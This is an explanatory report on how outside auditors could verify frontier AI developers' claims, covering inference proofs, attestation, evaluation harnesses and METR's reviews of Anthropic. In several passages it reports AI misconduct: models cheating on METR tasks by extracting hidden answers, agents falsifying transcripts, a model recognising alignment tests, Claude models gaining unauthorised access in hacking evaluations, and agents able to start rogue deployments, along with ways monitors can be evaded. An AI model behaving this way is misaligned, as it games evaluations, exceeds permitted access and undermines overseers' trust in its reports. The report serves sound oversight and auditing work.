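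Much of the difference comes from how well engineers have optimised the routines. According to *LLM-42*, the early batch-invariant routines for matrix multiplication did not split long sums among parallel threads or use newer features of the chips, while NVIDIA's library does both. Zhao and colleagues found that batch-invariant multiplication could be 36 times slower for matrices with very long sums, but the gap was much smaller for other shapes. DeepSeek wrote its own batch-invariant libraries. The 56% loss also occurred because one request forced the whole batch onto the slower routines.

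The speed of deterministic inference also depends on the workload. CoRun, the system that Zhao and colleagues built, keeps the fast routines but processes each new prompt alone, then pads every batch to the same size with dummy tokens. One step with 32 requests took 19.4 milliseconds with normal inference, 32.6 with CoRun and 88.4 with batch-invariant inference. Across several workloads, CoRun's throughput was 15% to 324% higher than that of the batch-invariant mode. But CoRun was slower than that mode when only one request was active and there were more than 64 places to fill, so it suits large evaluation runs better than a chat service with little traffic. The test of its determinism was fairly small, with 32 prompts per model and up to eight tokens of output each, and the guarantee holds only for fixed hardware and software.

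A developer may therefore be right to object that deterministic inference would halve the speed of its current software, but that would not be a good reason to refuse to record batch sizes.

### Signed records

Checking a signed record takes much less computation than recomputing an output, but the record's value depends on who issues it. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) lists what a record of a training run could include: the versions or hashes of the data, code and software environment, the training settings and random seeds, the type of chip and its drivers, and hashes of the logs and the finished model. A signature over the record ties these claims to one model file, so nobody can later attach them to a different one.

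This position paper reports no measurements, and the scheme can't ensure that a signed claim is true. If the developer's own pipeline issues the record, the developer could train on one dataset, list another and sign the result. A pipeline can also be tricked, as when LiteLLM's pipeline signed a malicious release in October 2026.

In *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026), the training platform issues the record instead. A customer submits data, a model and settings but can't run code on the platform, which trains the model, hashes the files and signs the record. In tests, the platform detected unauthorised changes to all the files it covered, with negligible loss of speed. However, customers can only use pre-approved training procedures, which in the prototype are limited to fairly simple classification and regression tasks. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that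 a government consumer protection agency could back such a platform. But a frontier developer trains with its own code on machines it controls, so the platform's owner and the party under audit would be the same company.

A genuine signature may also cover a different file from the one that runs. Liu and Tsai point out that signatures typically cover a model's full-precision weights, while users of programs such as llama.cpp run a quantised copy, usually made by someone else. Signing the copy would show who made it, but not that it came from the signed weights. To show that, someone has to quantise the signed weights again and compare the files.

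Publishers rarely give enough detail for others to recreate a quantised model exactly. One publisher offered 23 quantised versions of a model with 0.8 billion parameters. Liu and Tsai could recreate none of them from the format name alone, but recreated all 23 exactly once they knew how finely the publisher had rounded each part of the model.

They recommend that whoever quantises a model sign a list of everything used to produce the quantised version, including the original weights, the rounding recipe, the calibration file and the build environment. The list would also help an auditor when the developer quantises its own models, since she may have tested the full-precision version. It would not help if someone had prepared the original weights so that harmful behaviour appears only after quantisation, because rebuilding the model from the listed inputs would reproduce that behaviour.

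### Attested hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that the rest of the machine can't read or alter. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes how an auditor can use this hardware to check which program ran. The hardware hashes the program as it loads, then signs a statement containing this hash and a hash of the input and output. The auditor hashes the published program herself, checks that the two program hashes match, and verifies the signature with a key from the chip maker or cloud company. She doesn't see any secret data the program used. In an experiment on Amazon's cloud, running the program in the protected area made responses 25% to 38% slower. The machine cost 18.5 times as much per hour as a small ordinary one, mainly because it needed enough memory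 to hold everything in the protected area.

Memory is a bigger obstacle for large models. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, consider it impractical to run a whole large model in a protected area. In their system, AFTune, the provider runs the model on ordinary GPUs and commits to hashes of the numbers that pass between groups of layers. The client later chooses some groups at random, and the protected area recomputes only those. The client never sees the weights. But AFTune accepts small numerical differences, so it could miss the kind of fault that Chen's checks missed.

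Large companies have begun to use attestation for whole AI services. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* describes Google's Private AI Compute, which runs models on protected TPU servers, and a scheme that Anthropic published with the company Pattern Labs in June 2025. Google gives a server credentials only if its attestation matches "internal reference values". This protects Google against a tampered server, but an outside auditor would also need to know what software those values represent.

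Protected areas work better against remote attackers and other software on the same machine than against an owner with physical access to the hardware. An AI developer with its own data centre can open the machines, attach equipment and take its time, and if it extracted a signing key, it could sign false statements. Neither experiment tests this, because Jin, Duan and colleagues trust Amazon to measure the program correctly and protect the keys, and Jin, Zhang and colleagues exclude attacks on the hardware. Vandendriessche and colleagues also point to a history of leaks through side channels (indirect signs such as timing) in Intel's protected areas. An attestation is therefore better evidence when the machines belong to a cloud company with no stake in the audit.

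### Cryptographic proofs

A cryptographic proof can show which model ran without relying on trusted hardware. The developer publishes a commitment, a short string that fixes the model's weights without listing them. For each answer, it then produces a proof that those weights gave that output for that input, which anyone can check without the weights. Some systems also hide all information about the weights, which makes proofs attractive to companies that won't let an auditor recompute anything.

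These proofs used to take far too much computation for large models, but the best systems can now produce one in less than 100 times the time ordinary inference takes. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, which the company released as open source in November. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives its overhead as 70 to 95 times ordinary inference. Later in November, *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reported 41 to 50 times for a smaller model. One GPU took 92.5 seconds to prove a sequence of 4,096 tokens, which cost about 6 cents.

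Both systems prove the calculations of an integer-only version of the model, which companies don't normally serve. Solberg's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions. For FlashProve, the two versions disagreed at 7% to 9% of positions. A developer would have to serve the integer version for the proof to apply to its product. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a separate project by an independent researcher, aims to prove the ordinary calculations of unmodified serving software. This is closer to what an auditor needs, but a proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time.

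Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, accept a weaker guarantee in return for speed. The developer commits to all the internal numbers from a run. The verifier then picks a random path from the output back to the input and checks the arithmetic along it. Producing the proof takes milliseconds. In experiments, the method detected models that behaved very differently from the declared one, but it gives no assurance of detecting a small, targeted change, such as a backdoor.

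| System | Largest model with a reported cost | Cost of proving | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | 401 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active per token | 70 to 95 times ordinary inference | Integer version. By default, each proof covers only one token |
| Sable | 32 billion parameters | 41 to 50 times ordinary inference | Integer version. Proofs gradually reveal the weights |
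| FlashProve-Next | 0.6 billion parameters | 450 seconds of GPU time | Small model |
| Path sampling by Anchuri and colleagues | 7 billion parameters | Milliseconds | Aimed at substantially different models. Reveals some internal numbers |

The auditor still has to connect the commitment to the model she tested. For an open model under Sable, anyone can calculate the commitment from the published weights. For a secret model, someone with access to the weights has to confirm that the commitment matches the audited checkpoint. The auditor also relies on the software that checks the proofs. Solberg notes that FlashProve's protocol has a machine-checked proof, but its programs have only been tested.

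### Checking a monitor

In the imaginary audit, the developer claimed that a monitor had read every session of its coding agents in March. If the monitor is a language model, the auditor can recompute its verdicts like any other output. She takes a recorded session, runs the declared monitor on it with the same instructions and alarm threshold, and compares the result with the log. A match confirms the verdict on that recorded input, but it doesn't show that the record is accurate or that the log includes every session. If an agent had falsified part of its transcript, as some did in the Hugging Face case, the recomputed verdict would be based on the same false text.

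Jin, Duan and colleagues ran the only experiment described here that tested a monitor. The others used ordinary language models and image models. Jin, Duan and colleagues put the software that ran an AI agent and its monitor in a protected area on Amazon's cloud. They tried two monitors, the content filter Llama Guard 3 and a fact-checking program called Loki. They then changed a line of the monitor's code, a byte of the attestation or the agent's response, and verification detected the change in all 210 trials.

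This is good evidence that the attested program ran, but that program sent text to the monitor's model, Llama Guard, through an outside company's interface. The attestation therefore covered the code that made the request but not the model that answered it. An auditor would have to trust that company or obtain separate evidence about the model. Running a monitor also does not make an agent safe. Llama Guard caught only 54% of the unsafe examples in the test, and Jin, Duan and colleagues warn that a malicious developer could study an open-source monitor and find ways around it.

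Their system can reveal a missing record only when a user outside the company receives the response, since that user can ask for the matching proof and will notice if there isn't one. When a company's agents work on its own code, no outsider receives the responses, so an auditor wouldn't know which proofs to ask for.

The auditor would need a count of sessions that doesn't come from the monitor's log. MIRI proposes network taps, devices that record all traffic to and from the developer's machines, so that she can choose which of it to check. Cankaya's results suggest another check, though nobody seems to have tried it on a monitor. Because batch size affects rounding, an undeclared session can change the bits of the declared sessions that share its batch. If the log shows 11 sessions at some moment but the agents' outputs match only a batch of 12, one session may be missing. This check would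 not work if both batch sizes gave the same bits, or if the missing session ran on a server that the developer never declared.

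## Evaluation harnesses: how much the result depends on whose tools are used

An auditor who knows which model answered her test questions still has to work out what its score means. A language model only reads and writes text, so in a hacking test, for example, the evaluation harness runs the commands the model writes, returns the output and prompts it for the next step. If the harness has no tool for opening web pages, the model will fail every task that requires opening one, however capable it is.

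Harnesses also differ in how they handle memory. A long task can produce more text than a model can read at once, so one harness may cut off the oldest part while another replaces it with a summary (compaction). Most also stop the model once it has used a set number of tokens. Changing any of these settings, or the rules for retries and scoring, can change the score of the same checkpoint.

### Memory and tools

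ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games from the non-profit ARC Prize, shows how much the harness can change a model's score. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% in the official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after each action. OpenAI reran the public games with two settings it uses in its own products, keeping the reasoning between actions and turning on compaction. *Codex as a platform* (Bonamy and Choi, 2026), an article for software developers on OpenAI's site, reports that these settings raised the score on those games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the model's output to a sixth.

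ARC Prize replied that its official scores use one standard approach, without provider-specific settings, to keep comparisons fair. It has since tested a later OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, both ways on unpublished games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness, in which it carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. With a harness that preserves the model's reasoning and compacts long conversations, the score rose to 99.9% and the cost of the run fell from $26,000 to $19,000. This is better evidence than OpenAI's own comparison because an outside body ran both tests.

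CORE-Bench tests whether an AI agent can reproduce the results of published research. A Princeton team first tested Claude Opus 4.5 on it with the team's own harness, CORE-Agent. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, then sent the team a harness built on the company's Claude Code. According to *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, the model did drastically better with this harness, especially after the team fixed a few grading errors. Princeton University's *Claude Code* page lists a score of 78% for Opus 4.5 with Claude Code. The grading corrections make it hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the harness.

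Developers' harnesses do not always outperform an outside evaluator's. In February 2026, METR (2026) compared Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex with two harnesses of its own, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct lets the model act, shows it the result and repeats. Triframe has several copies of the model propose actions and rate them before each step. METR resampled its results many times to estimate how often each harness would score higher. With Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, which is almost no advantage. With GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%.

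One likely reason is that Claude Code and Codex are meant mostly for working with a person, while METR's tasks have no user. GPT-5 often finished a task in Codex by offering to do more if the user wanted. METR tested only one model in each product and thought small changes to its setup might have improved the results moderately. Still, the comparison suggests that a simple independent harness can be good enough for some software tasks.

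### Token budgets

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular gave models much larger token budgets than usual on private hacking tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that raising the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens per attempt let the models solve about another 8% of AISI's tasks. AISI used compaction so that the models could use the extra tokens.

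Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of a little over five points for each of about 4.6 doublings. Attempts with the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens, so a budget that was adequate for last year's models may be too small for this year's.

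AISI also tests models on a cyber range, a simulated network that the model tries to break into in many steps. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that raising the budget in these tests from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest budget, so the score there was a lower bound on what the model could do.

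When AISI estimates the length of hacking task that models can manage, it deliberately caps them at 2.5 million tokens and uses a simple harness. It acknowledges that this understates their ability, but without the cap they would solve so many of the tasks that AISI could not estimate that length or compare the models.

### Successes that came from cheating

METR's main measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in about half of its attempts. To estimate it, METR runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results, as its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task that takes a human expert time *t* is 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*), where *h* is the time horizon and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one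 half.

METR's estimate of a model's time horizon depends on what it counts as success. According to OpenAI's playbook, GPT-5.4's successes at first implied a time horizon of about 13 hours. Human reviewers found that the model had achieved some of those successes by exploiting flaws in the tasks, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours when those successes were excluded.

The problem was much worse with GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with ReAct. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the time horizon in three ways:

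| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. Few tasks in its collection are long enough to test such a model, so a handful of runs can change the estimate substantially. Counting cheating as failure may also underrate a model that could have solved the task honestly. If a developer gives an auditor only the final number, she can't tell which scoring rule produced it, so she needs the individual runs and their transcripts.

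METR thinks the harness's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can also affect how often a model cheats.

### From Vivaria to Inspect

In January 2026, METR replaced Vivaria, the software it had used for its evaluations since 2023, with Inspect, an open-source framework from AISI. Such software sets up the tasks, runs the agents and records the results. METR (2026) ran five models on the same tasks in both to see how much the switch affected the results.

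| Model | Time horizon in Vivaria (minutes) | Time horizon in Inspect (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 |

Only GPT-4o and o3 had statistically significant differences in task scores between Vivaria and Inspect, and both did better in Vivaria. METR concluded that Vivaria's prompts or other details had suited them slightly better. On a newer set of tasks, o3's estimates were almost the same, at 116 minutes in Vivaria and 119 in Inspect.

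The new tasks had a larger effect than the new framework. METR expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and corrected some of the old ones. GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55% and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, changes that METR attributes mostly to the tasks and to chance. This is fairly reassuring for an auditor who wants to replace a developer's framework with a competent independent one. But METR set up both sides of the comparison, so it is a weaker test than replacing a developer's harness with an outsider's.

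### Whether to use the developer's harness

In its May 2026 playbook, OpenAI asks anyone who tests its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline in Codex. It argues that evaluators using a weak harness miss abilities that real users, including malicious ones, could draw out, so a test of dangerous capabilities would make the model look safer than it is. OpenAI accepts that a fixed harness is better for comparing models, and cites METR's time-horizon tests as a good example. It also wants evaluators to report the harness, the budget and their checks for cheating, which would be useful whichever harness they choose.

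The results on ARC-AGI-3 and AISI's hacking tasks support OpenAI's argument. The request also goes against one of the company's interests, because a high score on a test of dangerous capabilities can create pressure to add safeguards or delay a release. On ordinary benchmarks, a high score helps market the model, so an auditor has more reason to be suspicious of such a request.

The case for an independent harness is that whoever writes the harness has a great deal of control over the result. The harness gives the model its instructions and often keeps the only record of what happened. A dishonest developer could write a harness that detects tests and gives the model worse instructions during them, or one that gives the model hints.

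There is no sign that Codex does either, and Codex is fairly easy to check because its source code is public. An auditor can read it, build it and run it on her own machine. But Bonamy and Choi point out that access to the model and OpenAI's managed services remain separate from the code. This matters because some features that raise scores depend on the developer's servers. ARC Prize describes the reasoning that its second harness preserves as "opaque", because the harness can send it back to the developer with the next request but the evaluator can't read it.

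Running both harnesses therefore seems best when the budget allows. If the model does much better in the developer's harness, the auditor's own may be too weak, or the developer's may give the model help that users would not get. If it does much worse, the developer's harness may be limiting it. The auditor would have to read transcripts and change one feature at a time to find out. The ARC-AGI-3 scores combine the effects of preserved reasoning and compaction, so they don't show how much each contributed.

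Similar scores from both harnesses would not rule out a substituted model, because both send their questions to the same model on the same company's servers. The comparison could also miss a model that deliberately does badly on tests. OpenAI's playbook describes an evaluation in which Apollo Research told GPT-5.5 that high scores might block its deployment. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of the samples its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it recognised an alignment test, compared with none in the control condition. A model that recognised tests and did hold back might do so under either harness.

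The two harnesses may also use the same scoring program. In the February comparison, METR found that its scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks. It discovered this by reading the transcripts of tasks on which Codex or Claude Code had done much worse than METR's own harness. If the fault had affected all the harnesses equally, this comparison would not have exposed it.

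### Who maintains the independent harnesses

AISI develops Inspect, and other organisations can use and modify it. Inspect can also run developers' harnesses. METR used existing wrappers for Claude Code and Codex, and added messages about the remaining token budget and retries for timed-out requests. An auditor can likewise change the harness while keeping the tasks, budget and scoring fixed.

The SAgE team at Princeton runs the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which covers nine benchmarks, including tests of web browsing, coding, scientific research and customer service. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) found that earlier researchers had rarely tested models under the same conditions. They had run four or more of the models on the team's list in the same harness for only two of the benchmarks.

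Princeton University's *HAL* page reports 26,597 runs, but the team has paused adding new models, which makes the page less useful for auditing current ones. Princeton University's *CORE-Bench Hard* page provides encrypted transcripts with instructions for decrypting them, so outsiders can check how an agent got its score. Sharing transcripts this way would be good practice for auditors too, where confidentiality allows.

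These harnesses have independent maintainers but still use developers' software. To test a closed model, a harness has to use the developer's API, often through a client library the developer also wrote. A harness that uses LiteLLM to reach several companies' models would instead depend on a library that attackers compromised twice in 2026. When an auditor runs Codex inside Inspect, OpenAI's code still controls the agent.

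### Tying a score to a run

Even with a good harness, a developer could report a score from a different run or invent one. Scientific publishing has the same problem. In *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, Keita and Homan (2026) illustrate it by showing two tables of plausible results, both invented, and asking the reader which is real. The paper points out that working code shows only that it can produce results, not that it produced the published numbers.

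One proposal is for an observer program to monitor each experiment without changing it. The program would record the scores, hashes of the code, settings and printed output, and signs of real work such as memory use and GPU activity. An independent service would sign the record with a key that the researcher does not hold, and anyone could check the signature. Keita and Homan have built such a system, called K-Veritas, which already has a public registry of records.

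To get a different record accepted in place of the observer's, someone would have to forge a signature or find two records with the same hash, and the chance of either is practically zero. But this only protects the record after the observer has made it. Keita and Homan acknowledge that a subverted operating system could feed the observer false readings, and the service would then sign a false record.

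K-Veritas also makes it harder to run a test many times and report only the best result, because the service registers every run made under the observer, including failed ones. It can't count runs that the researcher made without the observer.

In an AI audit, the record would also not cover a model that ran on someone else's servers, a limit it shares with the attestation of the Llama Guard monitor. The observer never reads the dataset, because the data may be confidential, so the record might not show that someone had replaced the test questions with easier ones. An auditor would need to keep her own hash of the questions and check the model by a separate method.

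### When old results still apply

Developers change their systems often, and repeating every test after every change is expensive. *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* (Mukhopadhyay and Nalla, 2026) sets out when an old result can be used in place of a new one. The old result must be a pass, recent enough, and signed by an authorised tester. It must also match the current rules for that test, the current use of the system, and the current version of everything the test depends on.

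They built a program that checks these conditions before a release and tried nine ways of getting round it, such as editing a failed result or reusing one from another deployment. The program blocked eight, while a simpler one that only verified signatures blocked three. In the attempt that defeated both, the definition of the groups in a fairness test had changed, but the test's declared dependencies did not include that definition, so the old result still looked valid.

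Mukhopadhyay and Nalla replayed the history of 714 public machine-learning pipelines that use Data Version Control. This tool divides a pipeline into stages, such as preparing data or evaluating a model, and reruns a stage only if something on the stage's declared list of dependencies has changed. The researchers analysed the code to find what each stage actually used, then checked 38,083 commits (saved changes) to see how often the tool failed to rerun a stage when it should have.

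| What triggers a rerun | Stages rerun | Commits that reused an outdated result | The same, counting changes to the software environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared dependencies | 16.6% | 3.3% | 13.2% |
| Declared dependencies and imported code | 18.4% | 0.4% | 10.5% |
| Declared dependencies, imported code and environment files | 26.2% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Any commit | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The researchers found at least one outdated result in 31% of the pipelines. Evaluation stages had the highest rate, with 4.9% of the results that the tool reused out of date, compared with 2.8% for training and 2.0% for data preparation. Most of the changes were probably harmless. When the researchers examined 40 cases by hand, they confirmed an undeclared dependency in 36, but only 14 of the changes plausibly altered the result. They estimated that such material errors affected about 1.2% of all commits.

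One of the 714 pipelines estimates house values for property tax in Cook County, Illinois. In January 2024 its maintainers corrected a line in the evaluation script that had capped estimated values at 1 instead of raising lower values to 1. The script was not on the declared list, so the tool would have kept the old evaluation results. The maintainers added the missing scripts that August, and the researchers found no outdated results in the next 141 commits.

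Rerunning a random sample of old tests gives limited protection against outdated results. An auditor who repeats 10% of the reused tests at each release has a 12% chance of never repeating a particular test with a missing dependency over 20 releases. In the replay, 10% sampling reduced the number of commits with outdated results by at most 22% if the maintainers fixed only the dependencies it exposed. Adding all imported code to the dependency lists from the start reduced the number by 87%.

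These pipelines are public projects, and a frontier developer might keep better or worse records. The figures are probably too low, because the analysis could not find every dependency. An attempt to confirm 40 cases by running the code produced only three usable comparisons, mostly because files or packages were missing or the code failed. In one of the three, the output had changed.

An AI evaluation's list of dependencies should include the harness version, token budget, scoring rules and API settings, since each can change a score. Repeating an old test may also be impossible. When METR moved to Inspect and a new set of tasks, it re-estimated only 14 of 33 models, partly because some were no longer publicly available. It kept the old estimates for three early models in its long-term trend and marked them on the chart.

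## Inspections in practice: what the inspected party still supplies

Regulators in some industries run their own test facilities. Brundage and colleagues cite food safety, medical devices and car emissions as examples. They want something similar for AI audits, a secure environment where the company can neither watch nor influence the auditor's tests. In 2026, however, outside assessors of the leading AI companies mostly worked with models, records and equipment that the companies provided.

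Many of the published assessments come from METR, which takes no payment for this work, though companies have given it access and free tokens. Its website lists 15 evaluations of particular models since March 2023, 12 of them done in partnership with the developers. The other three covered models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team, Chinese developers that publish the weights of most of their models. Outsiders can run such models on their own machines with their own harness, but if a company keeps its weights secret, they can test only what it lets them access.

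### Reviews of a company's own report

In the lightest kind of assessment, the company writes a report on its own risks and an outsider reviews it. In October 2025, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models. Anthropic gave METR drafts of the report with and without redactions, and supplied more evidence in writing and in conversation. METR had to assume that many of Anthropic's answers were given in good faith. It did not think its methods would work against a developer that tried to game the review.

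The next reviews followed much the same pattern. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Claude Opus 4.6, found that the report mostly presented its evidence clearly but needed more analysis in places. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a section of another Anthropic report, on the risks of automating AI research. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version, and published both its original review and an updated one. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) lists some of the evidence carried over from the previous review, including five passages missing from the public report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

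An outsider who has only the company's material can find places where a report needs more analysis, as METR did with the Opus 4.6 report. She is less likely to find a false number, because the people who answer her questions probably rely on the same records as the people who wrote the report.

The latest reviews concern Anthropic's risk report of August 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither. METR made minor changes after feedback from the company and kept its conclusions.

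Anthropic gave METR the private version of its Risk Report and a large amount of other internal data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public report said AI had made Anthropic's research significantly faster "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private report put the central estimate just below two and called it more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public statement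 may well have been true, but a reviewer who saw only that version would have missed how close the company thought it was to a factor of two.

### Testing the models of four companies

In its pilot exercise of February and March 2026, METR itself tested models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave METR access that included the raw reasoning the models write before they answer. They also supplied non-public information about the models' abilities, how staff used and monitored the models, and the pace of progress.

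METR assessed whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have made it highly robust. METR could test the models' capabilities itself, but it had to rely much more on the companies' own descriptions of their safeguards. It also used findings from a separate exercise in which testers had worked inside Anthropic.

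The companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR calls a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. But they could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions. A company could also withdraw without public notice at any time before it approved the information about itself, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew.

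METR acknowledges the effect of these terms. It depends on good relations with the companies, and it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions, and there is no particular reason to doubt them. But an assessor that needs a company's permission to return has an incentive to soften its criticism, even if it takes no money.

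### Eleven weeks of records and interviews

METR had much deeper access for its study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

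Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though a speed-up of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. Part of the evidence was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that this score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

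METR did this analysis itself, but Brinsa writes that it neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, whose benchmark scores came from Anthropic. If Anthropic had run those benchmarks with a faulty harness, the error would have carried over into METR's estimate. The choice of data also seems to matter, since the acceleration fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. Rerunning the benchmarks in an independent harness might have helped METR choose between these explanations.

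METR's published report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), leaves out most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. Anthropic said it did this to protect secrets that might help its competitors move faster. METR could share its main conclusions freely, and it could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. The report includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the secret.

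Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, since details of how a company speeds up its research would interest its rivals. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR said the redactions left readers relying on its judgment "much more than would be ideal."

| Assessment in 2026 | What METR did itself | What the company supplied | Who could redact or veto |
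|---|---|---|---|
| February to March, four companies | Ran its own evaluations and wrote the public report | Internal models with their raw reasoning, and information on how staff used and monitored them | Each company could redact information about itself or leave silently. None could veto the report |
| October, Anthropic's section on misalignment | Reviewed the argument | The internal version of the risk report | Anthropic could do both, but did neither |
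| November, Anthropic's section on automated research | Reviewed the argument and recalculated some figures | The private version of the report and other internal data | Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had |
| November, speed of research at Anthropic | Analysed data and interviewed staff | Benchmark scores, internal records, staff time and free tokens | The same terms. Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence |

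The number of redactions is a poor guide to how independent these assessments were. Anthropic could have vetoed the entire October review, yet the review had no redactions, probably because the reviewers had seen so little that was secret. METR saw far more for the November study and had stronger rights to publish, but its readers got less of the evidence behind the conclusions.

### Working on the company's equipment

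On 15 October, while the longer study was still under way, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices, on company equipment, and can use its internal tools. Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings. But *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), an article in the French technology press, reports that the company can't veto their conclusions.

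Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to close the gap between what evaluators understand about a company's systems and what the company understands. It says evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

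Access of this kind helps most with completeness. An assessor who can search internal systems may find a model or project that nobody thought to mention, whereas a reviewer of a finished report has to guess what to ask about. Access does less to make the tools independent. The assessor reads the company's records through the company's search software on the company's laptop, so a company that wanted to hide something would control all three. The METR team therefore depends on Anthropic operationally, however independent its judgment is.

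There are sensible reasons for the arrangement. Few companies would let visitors copy their most valuable secrets onto outside machines, and an evaluator who has to build her own tools may learn less in the time she has. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, told the press that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. An outsider can't easily repeat a search someone else ran on a company laptop.

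### Records that the company missed

The company's own account of its records can be incomplete by mistake. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking evaluations. It had found them by having AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed a set of transcripts. Staff came across the missing set in August while assembling material for METR, and found that it contained a fourth incident, from January.

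Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. Finding all four is reassuring, but four cases are too few to estimate well how often the search misses something. Claude also would not have reviewed any transcript that lacked the signs the first scan looked for.

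The episode suggests that an outside assessment can improve a company's records before the assessor has read any of them, because the company has to collect the material and may notice what is missing. This helps catch honest mistakes, but a dishonest company would have had no reason to report the missing set.

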